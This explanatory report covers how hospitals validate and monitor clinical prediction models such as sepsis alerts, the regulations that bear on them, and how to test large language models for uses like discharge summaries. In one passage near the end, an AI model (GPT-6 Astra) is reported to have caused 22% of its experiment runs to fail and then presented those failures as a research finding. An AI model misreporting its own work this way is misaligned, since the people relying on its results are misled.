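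The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations give each model three owners: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. At Mayo, four members of the development team take month-long turns monitoring the model. The person who built it doesn't take a turn, because their job is to retrain it when necessary. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that a vendor has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product. They expect hospitals and vendors to share the work, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors making larger updates that need data from many sites.

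Mayo also has a four-colour system for telling clinicians about problems. Blue means normal operation and green a minor change to the screen. Yellow warns of possibly weaker performance, such as scores that are a day old, and leaves clinicians to use their judgement. Red tells them not to use the model, for example because an input is missing entirely. A plan for a sepsis alert could build on these rules:

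| Signal | Who responds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No new scores, or an important input missing | IT specialist, at once | Tell staff to stop using the model and return to the usual early-warning score |
| Scores out of date | IT specialist, same day | Warn staff and repair the data feed |
| Alerts double or halve within a week | Data scientist, next working day | Check the inputs, laboratory codes and mix of patients |
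| A CUSUM crosses its limit | Clinician and data scientist, within a week | Read recent charts to find the cause; recalibrate if only the predicted risks are wrong |
| PPV, corrected for treatment, stays below the threshold risk | The committee that approved the model | Raise the alert threshold or switch the model off |

The last rule follows from net benefit, which is negative when the PPV is below the threshold risk. The committee should allow for chance before applying the rule, because with 50 alerts and a true PPV of 15%, the measured PPV will fall below 10% in roughly one sample in nine.

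Any update makes the old baseline obsolete, so the team has to validate the new version and restart the charts. Jenkins and colleagues compare updating at fixed intervals with updating when monitoring shows a need. A fixed schedule is simpler, but a model can become inaccurate between updates. Updating on demand avoids unnecessary new versions but needs continuous data and staff to read the charts. For a model with few outcomes, a yearly review combined with daily checks on the data supply is probably more realistic.

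The plan should also say how to count alerts that staff ignore. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking the number of alerts, how often staff override them and how quickly they respond.

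These figures describe how staff use the model, and the hospital should keep them separate from the model's accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are correct, and staff acknowledge 40 alerts, including 16 of the correct ones. The PPV is 20%. If the hospital counted only acknowledged alerts, it would report 40%, and the figure could rise further as staff ignored more alerts. Ignored alerts still help with monitoring because they show what happens to flagged patients when nobody responds. But staff tend to ignore alerts for patients who look well, so the outcome rate after ignored alerts is probably lower than the true PPV.

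## Should every hospital validate models itself, and do hospitals do it?

Local testing, recalibration and monitoring take patients, data staff and money. Mass General Brigham and Mayo Clinic have all three, but a 25-bed rural hospital may have none to spare. Researchers largely agree that a model's performance varies between hospitals, but they disagree about how much of the testing each hospital should do itself. About half of US hospitals test the accuracy of all or most of their predictive models. Neither US federal rules nor the EU's AI Act requires a hospital to validate a model on its own patients before using it.

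### The case for testing at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), propose that hospitals test a model on their own patients before every deployment and at regular intervals afterward. They want this recurring local validation to replace external validation as the final check before use.

Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers usually validate a model on whatever dataset is available, which may not resemble the hospitals that will buy it. A few such datasets also cannot cover the differences between hospitals and over time. Many models use inputs that depend on how a hospital delivers care, such as which tests staff order, and the paper gives little reason to expect those models to transfer. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham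 and Mumbai, because patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

They see Epic's decision to fit its sepsis model to each hospital as a step away from the idea of one universal model. Software companies already work similarly, testing a model wherever they install it, monitoring it and retraining it when its performance falls.

Most of the evidence on sepsis models supports this assessment. For example, Michigan could not have learned from studies at other hospitals which alert threshold it needed for version 2 of Epic's model.

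Some claims about the advantages of local validation are too strong, however. Youssef and colleagues say it can robustly assess whether a model is useful and fair. But a silent trial cannot show usefulness, and a single hospital has too few cases in many patient groups to check fairness reliably. They also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent trial. The hospital would then need a second trial on new patients, like the one the Toronto kidney team ran.

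### What evidence from many hospitals adds

Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use and think researchers should not call any model "externally valid". But they want more studies covering many places and periods, because only such studies show how much a model's performance varies.

They also see a problem with journals that require one external validation for every new model, because a team that needs a single good result has a reason to report the most favourable dataset it can find. They propose instead developing models on several hospitals' records and leaving each hospital out in turn. With ten hospitals, the analyst builds the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test. This gives ten estimates of performance at an unfamiliar hospital before anyone deploys the model.

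Evidence from many hospitals can also rule out a bad model early. Suppose 200 hospitals are considering the same model and a local validation takes an analyst three months. If the model is useless, they will spend a combined 50 years of analyst time finding that out. They could all have learned this from a study at five hospitals. The external validation results for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model are reason enough for a hospital to look for another model before testing it.

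Such screening is still possible when every hospital trains its own copy of a model, because researchers can test the training procedure at many hospitals. The four-system study did this for version 2, which each system had trained on its own records. Its results indicate how well a locally trained copy tends to perform, but they don't guarantee how well the next copy will perform.

### Can a small hospital learn enough from its own patients?

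Recurring local validation is hardest for small hospitals, because many see too few patients with the outcome to reach even the old rule of thumb of 100 cases. Evidence from multiple hospitals can make up for this shortage only if a model performs similarly everywhere.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 0.65, so the model tended to predict too many deaths. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur there, or only about half as many.

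Now suppose that a small hospital has had 25 covid deaths of its own and also finds a ratio of 0.65.

| Evidence | Plausible range for the hospital's O:E ratio | Top of the range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 24 groups of patients elsewhere | 0.23 to 1.89 | about 8 |
| 25 deaths at the hospital itself | about 0.44 to 0.96 | about 2 |

The hospital learns more from those 25 deaths than from all the outside studies, because they show that the model overestimates risk there, which the outside evidence had left uncertain. This supports Youssef and colleagues' view that even a small amount of local data is valuable. Covid may be an extreme case, because death rates differed so much between countries, but the prediction interval was nearly as wide for the deep vein thrombosis model that Riley and colleagues examined.

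The comparison reverses for a model that performs similarly across hospitals. If the O:E ratio varied only between 0.80 and 1.25 between hospitals, a hospital would need about 75 cases of its own to learn as much. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a model's performance varies between hospitals, which a hospital cannot measure alone.

### Weighing outside results by similarity

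In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (May 2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues argue that a single AUROC or calibration figure from another hospital reflects both how good the model is for patients like those it was built on and how different the new patients are. They try to make this outside evidence more informative by measuring how closely each new patient resembles the original ones, which lets them separate the two effects.

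Their method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers train it on patients from the hospitals that supplied the model's data, so it rebuilds familiar kinds of patient well and unfamiliar kinds badly. The size of the error measures how unusual a patient is. An analyst can then use the scores in two ways:

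- If the model is meant for the original hospitals, the analyst gives more weight to outside patients who resemble the original ones and checks whether performance matches the internal validation.
- If the model is meant for the new hospital, every patient there counts equally, and the analyst reports performance separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. They built a logistic regression at four hospitals, tested it at the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. Without the weighting, the model did worse than in internal validation at four of the five. With it, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four, which suggests that the patients differed and the model was sound for the kinds of patient it was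 built on. A clear gap remained at Hospital 5, where surgeons had inserted the valve through the leg in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals, though the weighting may not have captured everything else that differed.

The model's predictions were markedly worse for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. These patients made up a substantial share of the total at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, so the researchers recommend adapting the model there. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few unfamiliar patients, and the researchers think the model could be used unchanged there if software withholds predictions for those patients.

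These comparisons are harder to interpret because the Brier score depends partly on the death rate. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. Even when every predicted risk is correct, the score rises with the death rate until that rate reaches 50%. Correct predictions score 0.029 if all patients have a true risk of 3%, and 0.090 if all have a true risk of 10%. Unusual patients may have died more often, so the Brier scores alone cannot show that the model was less accurate for them.

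The Dutch hospitals were also an easy test in one respect. They all report to a national registry that fixes how each item is defined, so differences in record-keeping, which caused many of the failures in other studies, were unlikely to appear. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar patients and that the method may not suit small or very mixed populations.

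The method could still help a small hospital before it has recorded many outcomes, because the similarity score needs only the patients' predictors. A developer could share the trained autoencoder without sharing any patient's record, and the hospital could find out within weeks how many of its patients are unlike those the model was trained on. A high share of unfamiliar patients would be a good reason not to rely on results from other hospitals. The model could still be inaccurate when the share is low, as Hospital 5 shows, because the relation between predictors and outcome may have changed.

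These arguments favour testing in stages. Developers and independent researchers should first test a model at several different kinds of hospital to show that it is worth considering and how much its performance varies. Each hospital should then run a local test, sized to the number of cases it can collect. Even the smallest hospital can check its data feed, count the alerts, and compare predicted with observed cases to detect a large error.

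### What American hospitals report doing

The US government funds a yearly survey in which hospitals report how they use information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. In an earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

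| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Did this for any model | Did this for all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after introducing them | 79% | 58% |

In 2023, 63% of these hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% had tested them for bias, so thorough testing became more common within a year. These figures are close to the 61% and 44% that Nong and colleagues reported, which probably also describe hospitals that tested most of their models. The 2023 survey did not cover monitoring.

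In 2024, about 50% of all American hospitals, counting those that use no models, tested the accuracy of all or most of their models. Another 21% used models but did not test accuracy this widely. About 41% of all hospitals monitored all or most of their models. Some respondents did not know what their hospital had done on accuracy (15%), monitoring (18%) or bias (21%).

Hospitals probably test less than these figures suggest. Usually the chief information officer answered for the hospital, and nobody checked the answers. Hospitals could report testing for accuracy whether they had compared a hundred predictions with their records or run a five-month silent trial. The survey also counted models that forecast missed appointments or simplify billing, so a hospital may have tested most of its models but not its sepsis alert. Only 51% of hospitals responded, although Chang and colleagues weighted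 the results to allow for this.

Small and independent hospitals use predictive models much less than others.

| Hospitals with higher use | Share using models | Hospitals with lower use | Share using models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 400 beds | 96% | Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% | Rural | 56% |
| Not critical access | 80% | Critical access | 50% |
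| Non-profit | 80% | Government-owned | 44% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | Customers of other vendors | 50% |

The kinds of hospital that were less likely to use models were also less likely to test the ones they did use. Local testing is hardest at these hospitals, and their patients may differ most from those at the large centres that supply much of the training data. Their lower use of models is less concerning and is not a safety problem in itself, since a hospital without a model has nothing to validate.

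In 74% of hospitals using models, more than one group was accountable for evaluating them. Dedicated committees were the most common accountable group (66%) and IT staff the least common (41%). Several groups can check each other's work, but each can also assume that another has looked at the alerts.

### Shared testing for small hospitals

A small hospital can get a local test by being part of a larger system. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals got a silent trial because they were in a group of nine hospitals.

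Independent hospitals would need an outside service. In 2024, a group that included Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, who had both proposed recurring validation, called for a national network of laboratories to test health AI. Testing a model on a laboratory's own collection of records is another external validation. It can screen out poor models, but it does not show how a model performs at a hospital whose records are not in that collection.

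A service that works on the hospital's own records comes closer to local validation. It could supply the protocol, the outcome query, the statistical code and someone to interpret the results, leaving the hospital only to match the model's inputs to its records and have clinicians read a sample of charts. In 2024, Epic released free software that runs some of these analyses on a hospital's own data.

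Small hospitals could also use one protocol and share their summary figures. Ten hospitals with 30 sepsis cases each would have 300 cases between them, enough for a fairly precise average. Together they could check whether their results differ by more than chance, which none of them could do alone. If the results are similar, each hospital can rely more on the shared figure. If one hospital's ratio differs greatly from the others, its staff know to look for a cause in its records or patients.

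### American rules for devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, before companies may sell them. Its requirements apply to the manufacturer, so a hospital that buys a cleared model does not have to repeat the manufacturer's tests.

Most sepsis alerts have not gone through FDA review. That began to change in May 2026, when Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, which runs continuously on all hospital patients. According to the announcement, which Health IT Outcomes published as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, sepsis products cleared earlier worked only after a clinician suspected sepsis, and continuous monitors had historically been outside the agency's oversight.

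The company points to a 2022 study of 764,707 encounters at five hospitals, in which its system detected 82% of sepsis cases and doctors confirmed about one alert in three. It says patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts in time. That comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because patients whose clinicians responded quickly may have differed from the others. The clearance gives a hospital more assurance than it had for version 1 of Epic's model, but the alert rate and PPV at another hospital could still be quite different from those in the study.

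The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining at individual hospitals, and the manufacturer would still be responsible for the testing.

The FDA is also consulting on devices that use generative AI. ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, has asked for change control plans to apply to these devices as well (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

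### The rollback of disclosure rules

Many prediction models reach hospitals inside health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Since January 2025, its rules have required developers of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), this information covers who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed in validation and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

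In October 2026, ONC finalized a rule, known as HTI-5, that removes both requirements. The original proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the information requirements, often called model cards. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the old requirements formally remain in force until then.

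ONC gave three reasons for the proposed removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and other federal rules already address algorithm safety. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards mainly helped the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's models, so a nurse who never reads one may still benefit from the committee's decision.

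The cards could not replace local testing. But a hospital that knows the training population, the outcome definition and the test method can repeat the developer's test on its own patients and compare the two results fairly.

The federal health department's nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision-support tools. The rule does not specify a test or a sample size. A hospital could meet it partly through a subgroup analysis, but the rule does not require the hospital to check whether a model is accurate overall.

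### Voluntary standards

In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, introduced a certification for the responsible use of AI. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the certification recognises organisations that can show effective data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and safety evaluation, and staff training. The Commission's leaders say they designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

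The certification builds on 2025 guidance in which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, asked hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias and to monitor their quality. Both the guidance and the certification are voluntary, so they are most likely to influence hospitals that already have a committee and data staff.

### The EU's AI Act

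The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them in their work. A hospital that buys a model is normally a deployer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers many diagnostic and risk-scoring tools.

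Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable and representative data, and monitor the system after sale. Khan and Saeed interpret the Act's accuracy requirement to mean that systems need validation across different institutions, devices, patient populations and workflows. This would be multi-site external validation, which would not guarantee a test at each hospital.

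Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. If they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and representative for the system's purpose. This input data requirement comes closest to a local testing duty, and a hospital would need to check how it had matched the model's inputs to its records. But the Act does not require the hospital to compare predictions with its own patients' outcomes before using the model.

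A hospital can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Retraining a model in a way the original provider had planned and assessed would probably not count, but a hospital that changed the model on its own initiative could take on all the provider's duties. The Act may therefore discourage hospitals without legal and technical staff from making more ambitious local adjustments.

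None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as prioritising emergency calls, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Khan and Saeed note that the amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements where device law already gives equal protection, so the duties could change again before 2028.

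### Who has to test on local patients?

| Rule or standard | Position in early December 2026 | Who has duties | Must anyone test on the hospital's own patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | In force | Manufacturer | No; the manufacturer supplies evidence from its study sites |
| FDA change control plan | Available to manufacturers | Manufacturer | Only if the accepted plan includes local testing |
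| ONC disclosure and risk management rules | End on 28 December 2026 | Developer of certified record software | No |
| Federal nondiscrimination rule | In force | Hospitals with federal health funding | Not explicitly; they must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
| Joint Commission certification | Voluntary, since June 2026 | Hospitals that apply | They must show monitoring and safety evaluation |
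| EU AI Act, providers | Medical device duties start in August 2028 | Developer or seller | Not at each hospital |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Medical device duties start in August 2028 | Hospital | No test before use; they must monitor the system and check input data they control |

A hospital can use its contract to get some of what the rules do not require. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for the 31 pieces of information in the purchase agreement and again with every update. The hospital could also ask for the right to run the model silently before paying in full, and for the stored scores in a form its own analysts can use. Large health systems can negotiate these terms more easily than the independent hospitals that test least, unless those hospitals buy together.

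## What does this imply for general-purpose models used in a new setting?

A clinical prediction model is built to predict one outcome, so a hospital can test it against that outcome. Many hospitals also want to use large language models, which generate text in response to a written instruction (the prompt). These models can summarise a patient's notes, answer questions about them or draft a letter. Their training data is far more varied than any risk score's, so they might depend less on one hospital's practices.

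Broad training can reduce the amount of local data a hospital needs, but it does not reliably keep performance from dropping.

### Foundation models trained on health records

A foundation model learns general patterns from a large dataset, and analysts then adapt it to particular tasks. Foundation models for health records learn by predicting missing or later entries in patients' histories, so this first stage needs no outcome definition. In principle, a hospital could take a model trained at another hospital and fit only a small model of its own on top.

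Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, tested a foundation model trained on Stanford's records at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They used the model unchanged to turn each Columbia patient's history into a set of numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each prediction task, using up to 100,000 Columbia patients with known outcomes. The Stanford model did consistently worse than the same kind of model trained at Columbia, and it also did worse than conventional models built for each task.

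Record-keeping may explain much of the loss. Columbia recorded an average of 118.4 distinct events per patient per year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford, so an ordinary Columbia patient's history would resemble that of an unusually ill Stanford patient. The experiment covers only one model and one pair of hospitals.

Jeanselme and colleagues tested six foundation models trained on a hospital's own records. When few patients had known outcomes, the best of them beat the conventional models, except for conditions that affected fewer than 1% of patients, such as ischaemic stroke. But the model that ranked Columbia's patients best came sixth of seven for calibration, so a hospital would still have to check its predicted risks.

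*PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a foundation model built for intensive care. Its developers retrained the model on growing shares of the patients in three outside collections of records. Even small shares improved its predictions quickly. With 30% of the local data, it beat models trained from scratch on all the local data in every collection except eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals and may have had enough data to make pretraining unnecessary.

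The contrast may be due to how the two studies adapted their models. The Columbia team left the foundation model unchanged and fitted only the final step, while the PULSE-ICU team adjusted the model itself. Both approaches still require a hospital to collect local outcomes, and 30% of a research collection can be thousands of patients. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, name limited data and resources as the main obstacles to adapting such models locally.

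### Language models on unfamiliar notes

A language model can read clinicians' notes directly, which spares the hospital some of the work of matching inputs to fields. But *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) points out that an institution's culture, its billing practices and the style of individual clinicians all shape the notes. It warns that models tuned on one large institution's data can do significantly worse in another health system, and that researchers have no standard way to measure the gap.

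*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) measured one such gap for CELM, a model that writes a report from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers compared two versions on the same patients, one trained at the patients' own site and one at another site.

| | Trained at the same site | Trained at the other site |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in words with the real report | 0.56 | 0.36 |
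| Similarity in meaning to the real report | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The researchers conclude that the transferred model kept much of the meaning but did not follow the local style of reporting. That is probably true of the average report, but it doesn't establish whether the findings were correct. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn that measures of similarity in meaning can miss negations, numbers and names. For example, such a measure could score a report of "no seizures" as very similar to a report of "seizures".

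General-purpose models did well in Finland on a narrower task, finding information already in a patient's record. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 of them on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model answered 95.3% correctly, and one less than half its size answered 95.1% correctly. The task did not depend on how illness and outcome are related at that hospital, which is the part of a risk score that most often fails to transfer.

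The study asked about nine questions per patient. At 95% accuracy, about 35% of patients would have at least one wrong answer if errors fell at random.

### What carries over from risk scores

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model performed differently across hospitals for reasons that also apply to language models, whose answers depend on the inputs they receive. If nurses record allergies on a separate form and the software passes only the doctors' notes to the model, its summary will omit the allergies, no matter how capable the model is.

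The definition of a correct answer matters as much as the definition of sepsis did. Suppose two hospitals grade the same 100 summaries. One counts every missing medicine as a serious error and reports an error rate of 12%. The other counts only omissions that could harm the patient within a month and reports 3%.

Timing can distort the test too, as it did in the sepsis studies. Stored records may include laboratory results that arrived after the patient went home, which a live system would not have had when it wrote the summary.

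A model's summaries can also create a feedback loop similar to treatment feedback. Once a doctor signs a summary, it becomes part of the patient's record, and the model may read it at the next admission. If the first summary contained an invented diagnosis, later summaries may repeat it, and a grader who checks them only against the record would mark it as correct.

### What has no counterpart in a risk score

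| | Risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One number | Text that can be wrong in several ways at once |
| Correct answer | A recorded outcome | Often several acceptable answers, which clinicians have to judge |
| Cut-off | An alert threshold | None, and each kind of error has its own cost |
| Same input twice | Same score | Possibly different text |
| Uses | One | Whatever staff ask for |
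| What can change the results | Patients, records, retraining | All of these, and also the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and the vendor's updates |

Sensitivity to wording is easiest to see on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that Google researchers built from tasks most people find easy, such as counting objects in a photograph. Its 544 questions are arranged in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes of name, order or layout. In one group about spatial reasoning, 18 models each attempted every question six times. They failed 78 of 108 attempts at one version, but only 11 of 324 at the other three combined.

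Many hospital systems also search a collection of documents, such as local treatment guidelines, and add the passages they find to the prompt. If the collection still contains last year's antibiotic protocol, the model may recommend an outdated antibiotic. Replacing the document changes the answers even though the model stays the same.

The vendor can change the model itself. During the Google study, the provider withdrew one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and redirected its requests to a newer version, so Kelly and colleagues had to leave it out of their results. Hospital staff would have seen the same interface with a different model behind it. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version, which the vendor does not update. The test is then valid for that version, but the vendor can still stop offering it.

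New versions also come out faster than hospitals are used to testing them. Of the 18 models in the Google study, published in November 2026, 16 had come out since the end of July. Mass General Brigham's silent trial of a sepsis model took five and a half months, longer than many of these models had existed when the study was published.

### Why general scores do not settle local performance

A hospital choosing between language models will find many published scores, and these can rank the models differently. The table compares two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

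| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 65% | 82% |
| Humanity's First Exam, one attempt | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 attempts correct | 92.4% | 73.7% |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models performed on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. People graded the work by the standard expected of employees, and no model fully met it on any task. Two models that roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index differed by 17 points on these tasks, and the lower-scoring of the two did better on Google's benchmark of simple questions.

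An average score can also overstate the quality of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the points on the grading sheet, and that every output would have needed revision or been unacceptable from a human colleague. In one task, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, ran an experiment with a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. The useful figure for a hospital is the share of summaries that a doctor could sign without correction, which an average over a grading sheet does not measure.

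Humanity's First Exam measures a different weakness. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total.

Ordinary questions would give a figure higher than 86%, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to a hospital that wants summaries of text. People who tried the final set without tools answered 91% correctly.

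A hospital can learn more from the pattern of a model's errors than from its average score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-attempt score of 97.8% would imply a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The actual figure was 92.4%, because the model nearly always failed the same few questions. Testing it on more questions would therefore have revealed more than repeating the same ones. Repetition revealed much more about GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, which answered 75% of questions correctly on one attempt and 61% on four attempts in a row.

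### A local validation for one use

A hospital can test a language model properly if it tests one use at a time. One use might be condensing a patient's discharge notes into a one-page summary for the family doctor, with a hospital doctor signing each summary.

The hospital should first write down which notes the model receives, when it receives them and who reads the result. It should then list the errors that could harm a patient, such as a wrong dose, an omitted allergy, an invented diagnosis or a missing instruction to follow up a test, and put clumsy wording in a separate category. McKinney and colleagues describe a live trial in which doctors recorded the type of each error in an AI-generated discharge summary, along with the severity and likelihood of the harm it could cause. A hospital could record the same three things.

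The test cases should be consecutive discharges, because staff who choose cases by hand tend to pick clear ones. The cases should cover every ward that will use the tool and include patients with long stays and complicated medication. Developers are unlikely to have trained the model on local records, which gives these records an advantage over public benchmarks and published case reports.

Clinicians then grade each summary against the patient's notes without knowing whether a doctor or the model wrote it. Including summaries written by doctors makes this blinding possible and provides a comparison, because a serious error rate of 1% is reassuring if the doctors' rate is 3%. Two clinicians should grade each summary independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If experienced doctors often disagree about what counts as serious, the hospital should clarify its definition before grading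 more cases.

### Checking an automated grader

Grading takes the most work. If checking one summary against the notes takes 15 minutes, having two clinicians each check the same 300 summaries takes 150 hours in total. A second language model can grade much faster, but the hospital has to test its grading before relying on it.

McKinney and colleagues recommend keeping the grader fixed throughout a study and choosing one from a different model family, because models can strongly prefer text from their own family. Hong found a similar bias in Epoch AI's tests, where models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for paid digital work, calibrated on earlier models, but still concludes that human judges are necessary. For example, in one deliverable GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking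 picture of a bathroom design, but the picture came from an image generator and the actual 3D model was malformed.

The simplest check is to run the grader on summaries that clinicians have already graded and compare the results. McKinney and colleagues suggest using the agreement between clinicians as the baseline. If few summaries contain serious errors, the estimate of the grader's sensitivity will be imprecise. For example, if clinicians found 20 such summaries and the grader caught 15, its sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 51% to 91%. The hospital can get more cases by deliberately inserting errors, such as a changed dose, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

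Like an alert, the grader has a PPV. Suppose 10 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the grader catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 8 bad summaries and about 30 good ones, so its PPV is 21%. It would still be useful, because clinicians would read 38 summaries instead of 1,000. But a hospital that took the 38 flags as its error count would report nearly four times the true rate.

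### How many cases, and how many repeats

A model may make serious errors even if a test finds none. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Cases graded, with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors a year at that rate, with 10,000 discharges |
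|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If clinicians find no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about one in every 100 summaries. If they find three, it could be as high as 2.6%. These figures assume that the clinicians catch every serious error. If they catch four in five, the rate could be as high as 1.25% even when they find none in 300 cases.

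Running the model five times on each of 60 patients also produces 300 summaries, but it is a poorer test because they come from only 60 sets of notes. An unusual combination of drugs that appears in one patient in 200 would probably be missing. Since doctors will normally see one summary per patient, one run on each of 300 patients gives the best estimate of how often they will encounter an error.

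Repeated runs show whether an error occurs by chance or every time the model is given that case. The hospital could run 50 of the 300 cases four more times each. If a summary omits an allergy in one run out of five, comparing two runs might catch the omission. If every run omits it, the cause is probably the notes, the prompt or the model, and running it again will not help. In the Google study, chance errors and consistent errors each accounted for about half of the shortfall on the strict score, on average across the models.

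The next step is a silent trial on live discharges, which can reveal notes that arrive late, summaries that take too long and requests that return nothing. Requests can return nothing even when the question is harmless. On Google's simple tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its length limit in 2.0%.

### Testing again after a change

A new model version, a reworded prompt, an updated document collection or a new template for discharge notes can each alter the summaries. So can lowering a model's reasoning effort to save money. Many models have this setting, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before answering. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on Humanity's First Exam fell by 18 to 20 points, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A hospital could not have known which model would perform worse at the cheaper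 setting without testing it.

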